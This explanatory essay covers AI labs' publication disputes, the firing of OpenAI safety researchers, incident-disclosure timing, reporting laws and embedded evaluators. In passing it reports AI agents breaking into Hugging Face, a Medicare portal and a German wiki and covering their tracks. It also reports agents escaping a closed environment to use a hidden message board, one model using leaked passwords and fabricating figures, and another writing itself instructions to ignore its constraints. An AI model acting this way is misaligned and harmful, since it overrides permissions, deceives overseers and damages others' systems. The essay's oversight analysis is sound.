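In October 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, submitted a paper to a conference with several Google colleagues and the linguist Emily Bender. The paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), describes the risks of ever larger language models, which take a lot of energy to train and pick up biases from collections of web text too big for anyone to check. Readers also easily mistake the models' fluency for understanding. Google had approved the submission, but in November managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google authors' names.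 She asked who had objected and why, and said that without an answer she would arrange a date to leave. On 2 December Google told her it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, but Gebru says Google fired her.

Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said that the paper had gone to review a day before its deadline instead of the required two weeks, and that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru's colleagues replied that nearly half of Google's papers went to review with a day's notice or less. Later that month, Reuters reported that Google had added a review for sensitive topics and had asked authors in at least three cases not to cast its technology in a negative light. In February 2021, Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who had led the team with Gebru and worked on the paper, for moving confidential files out of the company. She had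 been searching her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Current and former staff described a six-month embargo on strategically important papers about generative AI, and a reluctance to release results that made Google's Gemini models look worse than rivals. They also said DeepMind had blocked a paper on a weakness in ChatGPT because OpenAI might see it as hostile. DeepMind said its policy updates preserved its teams' ability to publish. A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers about security flaws, and said it gave other developers time to fix the flaws before publication.

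Wired reported a similar dispute at OpenAI that December. Four people told the magazine the company had become reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do. Tom Cunningham, an economist who left in September, wrote in a parting message that his team faced growing pressure to act as an advocate for OpenAI. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff the company should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research about them. OpenAI said its economists did rigorous work, including on where AI might cause disruption.

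| Disputed claim | Who made it | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| *Stochastic Parrots* overlooked improvements in efficiency | Google | Partly right. Google researchers calculated in 2021 that one estimate it cited, by outsiders without Google's data, was 88 times too high for Google's own computers |
| The energy use of large models would be a serious problem | Gebru and her co-authors | Some support. Google's emissions in 2023 were 48% above their 2019 level, mainly because of data centres and suppliers |
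| Language models only stitch words together, without meaning | Gebru and her co-authors | Hard to maintain in its strongest form since models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, though researchers still disagree about understanding |
| Google's review discouraged criticism of its technology | Google's critics | Supported by the internal communications that Reuters saw |
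| DeepMind tightened its publication rules | Its current and former staff | DeepMind confirmed that it was changing them, but not every detail |
| DeepMind blocked a paper to avoid offending OpenAI | Its current and former staff | Unresolved |
| OpenAI held back unfavourable economic research | People close to its economics team | Cunningham's message supports the claim of pressure, but does not identify a finished paper that OpenAI withheld |

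A single rejected paper rarely shows whether a company's reviewers are biased. Suppose a company's researchers write 60 papers that favour its products and 40 that don't. If reviewers approve 90% of the favourable papers and 45% of the others, the company publishes 54 and 18. Three-quarters of the published papers are then favourable, compared with 60% of those written. If the reviewers had applied the same standard to both kinds, they would have rejected four unfavourable papers instead of 22. Yet they may be able to cite a real flaw in each of the 22. To see the bias, outsiders would need the rejection rates for both kinds of paper, and preferably a few of the papers.

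Delaying publication is less damaging than refusing it, but it can still keep a finding from people who would use it. A six-month embargo could easily end after a developer has decided whether to release a model with the same fault.

### How long an investigation can justify silence

To judge how quickly a company disclosed an incident, an outsider needs to know when it happened, when the company discovered it, when it told the people affected and when it told the public. OpenAI was slow to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, but announced this soon after it did.

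In June 2026, an OpenAI agent also got into an Australian government portal for health statistics from Medicare, the public insurance scheme, and opened files. Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that by 24 September the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had complained to Sam Altman that OpenAI took "way too long to inform the Government". The public complaint came 12 to 16 weeks after the access. Google had a similar problem and took at least three months to confirm it, saying in September that its Gemini models had made intrusions during a test in May.

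The delays, June to September for OpenAI and May to September for Google, are counted from the event, so they could reflect quite different conduct. If OpenAI discovered the Medicare access in September while going through old records, it was slow to find the problem but may have reported it promptly. If it knew in June, it waited all summer to tell the government. The same applies to Google. The date of discovery matters more than the date of the event or the report for deciding whether a company concealed something, and it is the hardest of the three for outsiders to check.

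OpenAI may have disclosed some incidents late because it discovered them late. It spent the months after the Hugging Face attack reviewing what its agents had done, and by the start of October it had alerted more than 100 organisations. According to The Standard, the security firm Asymmetric Security reported that OpenAI's agents had covered their tracks after getting into government websites. But another case looks more like concealment. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, noted that OpenAI had reportedly known for months that its agents had hijacked a German wiki, and disclosed it only after independent researchers had. OpenAI has conceded that it needs clearer standards for disclosure.

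An investigation can justify some delay in telling the public. A company has to confirm that its own model was responsible, and an early announcement can be wrong or can reveal a vulnerability to other attackers. These are much weaker reasons to delay telling the owner of the affected system, who can fix the vulnerability and save the logs before they expire. Similarly, a heater company doesn't have to know why a switch sticks before it tells customers to unplug the heater at night.

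Existing practice suggests telling the victim of an incident within days and the public within about three months. European data protection law generally requires a company to tell the regulator within 72 hours of learning of a personal data breach, and lets it supply the details in stages. Google's security researchers normally give other companies 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Neither rule was written for AI agents, so they are only a rough guide. A company that needs longer can announce that an incident has happened and withhold the technical details.

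### The price of criticising OpenAI

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise it and to keep that promise secret. People who refused could lose their vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left that spring, refused to sign even though he expected to lose about $1.7 million.

Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. Vox then published company documents that gave OpenAI this power and carried his signature. The signature makes his denial less convincing, though it doesn't prove that he knew, because chief executives sign many documents they haven't read closely. Within days, OpenAI said it would not enforce the agreements and began releasing former staff from them.

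The threat of losing equity could have kept former employees quiet even though OpenAI never carried it out. Someone with $2 million of equity who sees a 5% chance of losing it by speaking out has an expected loss of $100,000. So the fact that OpenAI never took anyone's equity is weak evidence that the agreements did no harm.

Secrecy can't justify a promise not to criticise the company either, because an ordinary confidentiality clause already stops a former employee from publishing a model's design. The promise also stops her from saying she thinks the company rushes its tests, which wouldn't help a rival or a hacker. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* describes an open letter that current and former employees wrote soon afterwards, calling for a way to act if leading developers endangered safety.

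By October 2026, at least one senior employee, David Robinson, had been able to leave OpenAI and criticise it in The Atlantic. He had worked there for three and a half years, helped draft its *Preparedness Framework* and overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches, according to The Indian Express. His essay, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", said "the time for trial and error is over" and objected to *iterative deployment*, OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards as problems appear.

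Robinson wanted AI companies to rely more on safety experts from other fields. Mint reported that he also wanted new science to ensure that models behave safely when nobody is watching, before anyone builds much more capable ones. OpenAI replied that it paused training or held models back when it needed to slow down, and that it was expanding its work with outside evaluators.

Iterative deployment has some merit. It worked for GPT-4o's flattery, which was easy to spot and undo. It works much less well when a model breaks into another company, which nobody can undo, or hides what it is doing. Robinson's criticism carries weight because his job showed him more of what OpenAI knew at each launch than almost anyone else saw. But he criticized the company's culture and pace. A former employee can describe these freely and may still be unable to publish the test results that readers need to judge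 whether he is right.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worried for some time that developers would lose the ability to monitor the reasoning that models write out before they answer. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, the two researchers led an influential paper arguing that developers should preserve this ability. A model that did more of its reasoning without writing it down might be more capable, but it would be harder to monitor.

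In August 2026 Balesni and colleagues proposed that companies agree not to build models whose reasoning humans can't see. He says he had OpenAI's permission to discuss the proposal with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, and removed company secrets first. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI gave the investigators six days, and Korbak argued internally that METR needed more access. Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team, signed a public letter asking for AI development to slow down.

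On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation carried by Hindustan Times, describes OpenAI's search for the source of the leak and what followed. Security staff questioned several employees, including Korbak, Balesni and Wang, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see their chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of the chats were set to delete messages automatically. About a week later OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at the same hour and fired them. The Free Press Journal dates the dismissals to 1 October.

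| | The reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, and his use of unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He shared no company secrets, and had support from executives and board members |
| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and hadn't removed it when she asked. She opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it |

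All three fired researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI, and Greenblatt denies being The Information's source. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. Korbak thought his warnings about monitoring were the reason, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

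OpenAI says the three people it dismissed "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". Its research leaders wrote, in a statement reproduced by Financial Express, that the company had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the three had described, and that it had never fired anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI also told the Journal that it hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. It said it didn't object to Wang's access to the inbox in itself.

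### Judging the two accounts

The timing of the dismissals fits both explanations. They came about a month after METR and Redwood published their findings and three weeks after Balesni and Korbak posted blunt criticism online. They also came a month after the leak about Astra, which any company would have investigated.

OpenAI's earlier history doesn't settle the question either. The company fired another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, and that the real reason was a security warning he had taken to the board. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thought OpenAI's record made scepticism reasonable. But we would also expect two disputed firings over leaks from a company that is strict about them.

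One point in OpenAI's favour is that it had many other critics. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed the letter that Wang supported, and Korbak had posted in September that he was very happy to be allowed to say he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did. If the company had wanted to punish people for their opinions, it would have been odd to dismiss only these three. However, the three did work unusually closely with outsiders. According to KJZZ, OpenAI told NPR that the mishandling went "beyond" their work with an outside evaluation group, which implies that this work was part of the complaint. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR.

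It would help most to know whether OpenAI treated similar breaches alike, for example whether it would have fired an engineer with no interest in safety for discussing work on Signal with a friend at a supplier. OpenAI questioned other staff about the leak, but it hasn't said publicly what they had done or what happened to them. On 29 October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked OpenAI what the three had shared and with whom, why that warranted firing them, and whether it had dismissed others who raised concerns. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reported that the representatives wanted answers by 13 November.

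It is also unclear what information OpenAI thinks the researchers mishandled. Nolan cited a Bloomberg report that some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Whether the researchers leaked anything may be impossible to settle, because neither side can use the deleted messages as evidence.

OpenAI says that it keeps individual employment matters private, and Mowshowitz accepted that it might have legal and ethical reasons for this. Those reasons would explain why it hasn't published the evidence, but not why, by the researchers' account, it gave them nothing in writing. Balesni has publicly invited the company to write to them with specific concerns. OpenAI could do this privately, and the three researchers could then respond.

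The known evidence proves neither that OpenAI fired them for their views on safety nor that they gave away secrets. It seems fairly likely that their contact with outside safety groups played some part. If OpenAI did fire them for that contact, the firing might have been a reasonable response to a serious leak or a pretext for removing people who wanted more outside scrutiny. Charlie Bullock, an American lawyer, said existing law probably wouldn't protect disclosures to a private group in either case.

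### When the secret is also the warning

AI companies have secrets to protect. The Free Press Journal reported that police had recently arrested a man for allegedly bugging OpenAI's meeting rooms. A rival who learned how a model worked could save months of research, and someone who stole the model could remove its safeguards. Anthropic agreed in October to give METR's staff access much like an employee's, but it told its own staff not to share its models' architecture with METR.

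Secrecy about model design can also have a safety reason. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called The Information's story confused, but he also worried about starting a race to build models that nobody can monitor. If a new technique makes models more capable but less readable, publishing the details could lead other developers to adopt it.

But the same fact can be both a trade secret and a safety finding. An employee who tells an assessor "this model is harder to monitor because it reasons in a new way" has reported a danger and started to describe the design. The assessor can learn a good deal without knowing the design, such as how often monitors miss misbehaviour that they used to catch. However, she probably needs some design details to find out whether the fault can be fixed or whether the next model will have it too. A rule that bans all discussion of architecture to protect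 trade secrets may therefore also hide the cause of a serious safety problem.

A more workable rule would let employees report the effects of a design to approved assessors, and let a few of those assessors see the design under strict security. Every extra person who knows a secret might leak it, but the company can limit that risk by keeping the details on its own computers and checking who opened them.

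Unclear rules do more damage than strict ones. In their letter of 8 October, the three researchers wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety groups. They also said their own outside contacts took place "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. If that is true, employees couldn't be sure what was safe even when senior people had approved it.

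Fear matters most for problems that only a few people know about. Suppose five employees have noticed that a monitor is failing, and each independently has a 50% chance of telling an assessor. The assessor then has a 97% chance of hearing about it. If the dismissals cut each employee's chance of telling her to 10%, her chance of hearing falls to 41%. If only one employee knows, it falls from 50% to 10%. This could happen without OpenAI intending it, and it would happen even if the dismissals were entirely justified, as long as other staff couldn't see what the three had done wrong.

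The size of the effect is uncertain because the evidence comes mainly from the three and from what colleagues told them. Robinson's essay shows that not everyone was silenced, although he resigned before publishing it.

They had worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR, but METR was one of the assessors OpenAI signed up in November. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but pointed out that they fell short of Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic and give assessors an employee's level of access. Assessors with less access depend more on what staff tell them. Wang worried that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. OpenAI could reduce that fear by writing down what staff may tell METR and through which channel, and by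 promising not to fire anyone for following those rules.

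## Rules that make burying results harder

OpenAI could write rules for what its staff may tell METR, but it could also change them later. Other fields have tried rules that an organisation can't drop when they become inconvenient, and researchers have studied how well some of them work. A public list of studies makes results harder to hide, but it doesn't require a company to start a study. Protecting an engineer from dismissal helps only if she has found something to report.

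### Announcing a study before it starts

In Dye's model, companies can hide bad results because outsiders don't know which companies have results. Suppose the heater company had to tell the safety regulator about its test of two hundred heaters before starting it, and say what would count as a failure. If it then published nothing, customers would know that there was a result to ask for.

Drug companies have long had to send the FDA their trial plans to get a drug approved in the United States, so the agency knows about trials that never appear in a journal. In 2008 Erick Turner, a former FDA reviewer, and his colleagues used the agency's files to find out what had happened to 74 trials of 12 antidepressants.

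| The FDA's view of the trial | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

Doctors who relied on journals would have found 51 trials, 94% of them apparently positive. The FDA considered only 51% of all 74 trials positive. The published trials exaggerated the drugs' average effect by about a third, although every drug still beat a placebo in the FDA's data. Turner's team couldn't tell whether companies had held back the 23 missing trials or journals had rejected them. It is harder to blame the journals for the 11 published reports that presented a trial as a success when the FDA didn't consider it positive.

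One of the drugs was GlaxoSmithKline's paroxetine, sold as Paxil. In June 2004 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued the company, alleging that it had hidden trials in which the drug did no better than a placebo for depressed children and might have made some of them suicidal. GlaxoSmithKline had published one of its trials in children, and that paper presented the drug as effective. The company denied the claims and settled that August for $2.5 million, less than 5% of what the lawsuit said it had earned from prescriptions for under-18s in 2002. It also agreed to put summaries of its trial results online.

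Weeks later, the editors of several leading medical journals said they would publish only trials registered in advance. In 2007 Congress required companies and universities to register many trials and post the results. When Turner and colleagues repeated their study in 2022 with newer antidepressants, they found that journals had accurately reported just under half of the unfavourable trials, compared with 3 of 36 in the original study. The rest were missing or misreported.

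### Whether registration caused the change

Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) found an even bigger change in large heart trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, the year the public register ClinicalTrials.gov opened, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on their main measure, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later.

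Registration could have this effect by stopping researchers from choosing their main measure after seeing the data. Suppose a useless drug has a 5% chance of looking effective on any one measure. A researcher who can pick the best of ten independent measures has about a 40% chance of reporting a success.

But other things changed over the same years. By the 2000s many heart patients already took statins and aspirin, so a new treatment had less to add, and earlier trials may have already found the treatments with the largest benefits. Journals also began to demand fuller reports. And because large heart trials take years, some of those published soon after 2000 were planned before the register existed. With only one group of trials before the change and one after, we can't separate these explanations.

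Two other findings make registration a more plausible cause. Kaplan and Irvin noted that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the main one. If researchers had been free to promote those measures, the later trials might have looked much like the earlier ones. In 2004, An-Wen Chan and colleagues compared 102 Danish trials from the 1990s with their original plans. In 62% of the trials, the researchers had changed, added or dropped at least one main measure. Researchers did switch measures when few people could check, but these findings don't show how much of the fall from 57% to 8% came from preventing this.

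Registration also has to be enforced. Ben Goldacre's group at Oxford checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found that only nine had reported their planned measures correctly. The others had left some out or added new ones without saying so. The same group found in 2020 that only 41% of trials covered by the American law had posted results by the deadline, and 64% had posted them at all. The FDA could have imposed fines of more than $10,000 a day but had not fined anyone.

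AI developers have no such register. Listing every automated test would be useless, because a developer may run thousands in a day. A shorter list could cover the tests a developer relies on when deciding whether to release a model. If OpenAI had registered an honesty test for the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders could have asked for its successor's score on the same test. A developer could get round this by trying a test informally and registering it only if the model did well. Registration also wouldn't help with tests that a company never runs because its lawyers advised against them.

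### Paying people who report

Whistleblowers can reveal findings that no register lists. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 to see who had exposed them. Employees accounted for 17%, more than the companies' auditors (10%) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (7%), whose job includes catching fraud. Journalists and industry regulators each accounted for 13%.

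In 82% of the cases where an employee came forward and the employee's name was public, the employee reported being fired, resigning under pressure or losing responsibilities.

Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to report fraud. Under the False Claims Act, an American who knows of a fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Health care companies are especially vulnerable to such suits because the government pays so many of their bills. In one study, employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% of those elsewhere. Part of the gap may come from other differences between the industries, such as how many staff can see the false bills. The study found no sign that the rewards had encouraged more frivolous suits.

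Fraud has victims and often leaves money to recover, but a warning that an AI model is hard to monitor may come before anyone has lost anything. A whistleblower's share of the damages would then be worth nothing, and a share of a fine might not be worth much either. Suppose an AI researcher thinks that reporting her employer has a 20% chance of costing her $2 million of equity, an expected loss of $400,000. If the largest possible fine is $1 million, a 30% share would bring her at most $300,000.

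An employer can get around whistleblower protections by giving another reason for dismissing a whistleblower. The dispute over OpenAI's three dismissals shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether this has happened. An employer can also tell fewer people about a finding, which leaves fewer who could report it.

### What the law requires of AI developers

Most of AI developers' duties to report incidents now come from three laws. California's law requires developers to publish safety frameworks, share assessments of catastrophic risk and report serious incidents, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025).

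| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | The EU's AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025 for general-purpose models, with fines from August 2026 |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay", which a voluntary code puts at 2 to 15 days |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Staff who work on critical safety risks | None of its own, though the state's general employment law applies | The EU's general whistleblower rules |
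| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The fines under the two American laws are small. California's SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of their revenue for a year. Only the state attorney general can impose fines, according to Morrison Foerster (2025) for California and IRMI, a risk and insurance publisher, for New York. An injured person can't sue under New York's RAISE Act.

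SB 53 also defines a reportable incident narrowly. The definition covers death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or after a developer loses control of a model. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to get round its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

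The attack on Hugging Face might not have qualified. Nobody has reported injuries or anything like $1 billion of damage, and METR and Redwood thought that the agents rarely meant to deceive people. A state lawyer could argue that the agents deceived OpenAI by escaping a closed environment and using a hidden message board. But if it's debatable whether the best-known AI incident of the year counts, a company could probably persuade itself that many smaller ones don't.

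The 15 days run from when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that monitors its models less will have less to report. The reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the state's public records law doesn't cover them. The public gets an anonymised summary once a year, starting in 2027. In both states, the report has to include whether the incident involved internal use of a model.

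California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) added whistleblower protections to the state's Labor Code. They cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, if they reasonably believe that their employer has broken this law or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell their directors about the reports every quarter. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This is an improvement because an employee could rarely prove her employer's motive by herself.

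However, SB 53 protects a report only if it goes to the state attorney general, the federal government or someone inside the company with the authority to deal with it. A researcher who took the same concern to METR would have no protection under the law. It would also have done little for the testers who thought GPT-4o felt wrong, because few people in April 2025 would have called flattery a catastrophic risk. And it offers whistleblowers no share of a fine.

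SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A similar law for cigarettes might have prohibited some of the tobacco companies' public claims, though a company can avoid violating such a law by saying less.

The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. This addresses strategic ignorance, but a provider can still run weak tests. Under the code that accompanies the Act, providers should also use independent outside evaluators, with exceptions such as for a model similar to one already shown to be safe. The Act's duties apply to models on the European market, so a model that a company uses only in its own laboratory in California may escape most of them.

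Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law, including the duty to publish a safety framework, rather than whether its models are safe. A developer can make the audit easier to pass by promising less in its framework. The scores that Stelling and colleagues gave 12 companies suggest that most frameworks already promise little.

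### Promises without a law

OpenAI set up its own system for reporting model misbehaviour in September 2026, after outside researchers revealed what its agents had done to the German wiki. The researchers had found roughly 17,000 posts, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI promised rules for disclosing such cases the day after the researchers published their report.

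OpenAI published them on 16 September, along with a new web page and six more incidents. *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) describes the six, which all came from unreleased research models or training runs. In one, a model looking for a company's earnings figures searched public code for leaked passwords to data services and used one it found. When it still couldn't find the figures, it made them up. In another, a model in training added instructions to its own working summaries, including some to ignore its constraints. OpenAI found 27 of these summaries.

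The six incidents OpenAI published were embarrassing, and outsiders would have had little chance of finding most of them. But OpenAI decides whether an event counts as misbehaviour, when its investigation is finished and how much to say. Readers don't know how many incidents it looked at before choosing these six. It would help if OpenAI numbered and dated each incident when it opened an investigation, and published that list even when it withheld the details. Readers could then see which reports were missing, as they can on a register of clinical trials.

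Later that month Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a voluntary pledge to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (2026) pointed out that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders can see, which risks they investigate and what they can tell the public. A signatory could therefore fulfill the pledge by choosing a sympathetic auditor and giving it an easy question to investigate.

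Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. Tom's Guide noted that the two companies already ran a joint business group. Accenture may evaluate Anthropic honestly, but it is less independent than an organisation with no other business with Anthropic, because it has more to lose from a harsh report.

### Evaluators inside the company

An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor who works inside a developer, with access to its models, staff and records. This may be the broadest remedy, because the evaluator can read results that managers left out of a presentation, compare the company's public claims with its files, and sometimes run a test that the company has avoided.

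*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that some faults are almost impossible to find without testing from inside the company. When METR tested Anthropic's monitoring this way, it found that changing one setting relabelled an agent's activity, so the monitors ignored it. METR said this would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's systems.

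Other industries have long had government inspectors on site. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear plant, and American slaughterhouses can't operate without a federal inspector present. Those inspectors have legal authority, whereas an AI developer can choose its evaluators and ask them to leave.

Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have the same access as the developer's own staff doing similar work, and anything else they request unless the developer gives a specific reason for refusing. They also want evaluators to stay permanently. A developer that schedules each visit may invite evaluators when it expects a good result. But a permanent evaluator may become too friendly with the staff. Possible remedies include rotating evaluators, having colleagues outside the company check their work, and making them wait before taking a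 job with a developer they assessed. Some senior American bank examiners have to wait a year.

By late November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were the only developers known to have agreed to embedded evaluators under these new arrangements, on terms that differ a good deal. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft had expressed general support. Six METR staff began work at Anthropic in October, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, and OpenAI announced four pilots on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

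| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, records and approved staff | A handful of models and selected tests and records |
| What the developer can remove from reports | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Confidential information, but not because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and every result about internal-only models |
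| What the evaluator can say about the limits | Whether it thinks a removal was justified | How removals affected its conclusions | What access it asked for and what OpenAI refused |

Anthropic has given up any right to block METR's reports. It wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wanted to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that METR's team may not share what it learns with colleagues on other projects, even those who also work with Anthropic. Anthropic also calls SecureBio, which studies biological risks, an evaluator, but SecureBio does narrower reviews and needs the company's permission to publish.

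OpenAI's assessors get less access than Altman pledged. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. METR will at first study only OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower project than it proposed. Goodfire, the fourth group, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers find and fix problems, though it also plans to publish some of its findings.

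NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes similar complaints. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on the approved list, even if the employee approached them. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the group that reported on the wiki, told NPR that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, which is fair, but Altman had described the access he meant to give. OpenAI also said that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

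Apollo also can't publish what it learns from a conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a month. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and the records are unclear, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and that this limited Apollo's conclusions, but it can't say what the engineer told it. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also makes spoken warnings from staff, which mattered so much before Challenger's launch, the evidence that outsiders are least likely to see.

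Balesni, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, wrote that in his last week he had watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access, Mowshowitz reported. Balesni said he had asked colleagues why the auditors needed to negotiate after Altman's pledge. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, objected in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI approves many of the individual evaluators. A company may reasonably screen evaluators for security risks and conflicts of interest, but it could use the same power to turn away a critic.

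### What developers will let the public know

Developers will probably admit more evaluators if they can keep bad findings private. Charnock and colleagues describe options ranging from publishing nothing to publishing a detailed report with the evidence. One is an exit clause, which lets a developer block the findings but requires an announcement that the assessment took place.

Suppose four of ten developers have a serious hidden fault. If every report must be published, perhaps six developers agree to an assessment, only one of which has a fault. The public learns about that fault, and the other three stay hidden. If an exit clause lets developers block publication, perhaps all ten agree. The evaluators find all four faults, and the four developers block the reports. Those developers now know about their faults and can fix them, but the public learns about none.

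Without the announcement, readers would see only six good reports and might conclude that the industry was safe. The announcement works like an entry in a trial register, because readers can see that four other assessments have no published findings and can ask why. The signal is imperfect, because a developer might also block a report to protect a real secret, and readers may not be suspicious enough, as Jin and colleagues found in their experiment.

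Charnock and colleagues prefer detailed reports at least every three months, with evaluators controlling the text and developers able to remove only narrow kinds of sensitive information. OpenAI had more power than that over the report on the Hugging Face attack, and could remove any non-public information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. METR and Redwood still published a good deal, but when a company has such a broad right to cut, readers depend on its restraint.

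The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal-only models is more worrying, because the models in the most serious recent incidents were often internal ones. Transluce's full findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the people who oversee OpenAI should hear about a dangerous internal model, whereas NASA's launch officials did not hear about the O-ring problem. The public would have to wait for OpenAI to disclose it.

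A developer can also get around its evaluators without breaking any of these terms. Staff might move an awkward discussion to a channel that the evaluators can't read, or a manager might keep a project outside the agreed scope. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedded evaluation may not achieve much if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. To deal with the last problem, Charnock and colleagues propose making one senior employee responsible for responding to the findings. Unresolved concerns would go to the board, and the most serious would eventually go to the government. Government involvement would require an agency with the expertise to understand the warning and the power to stop a release.
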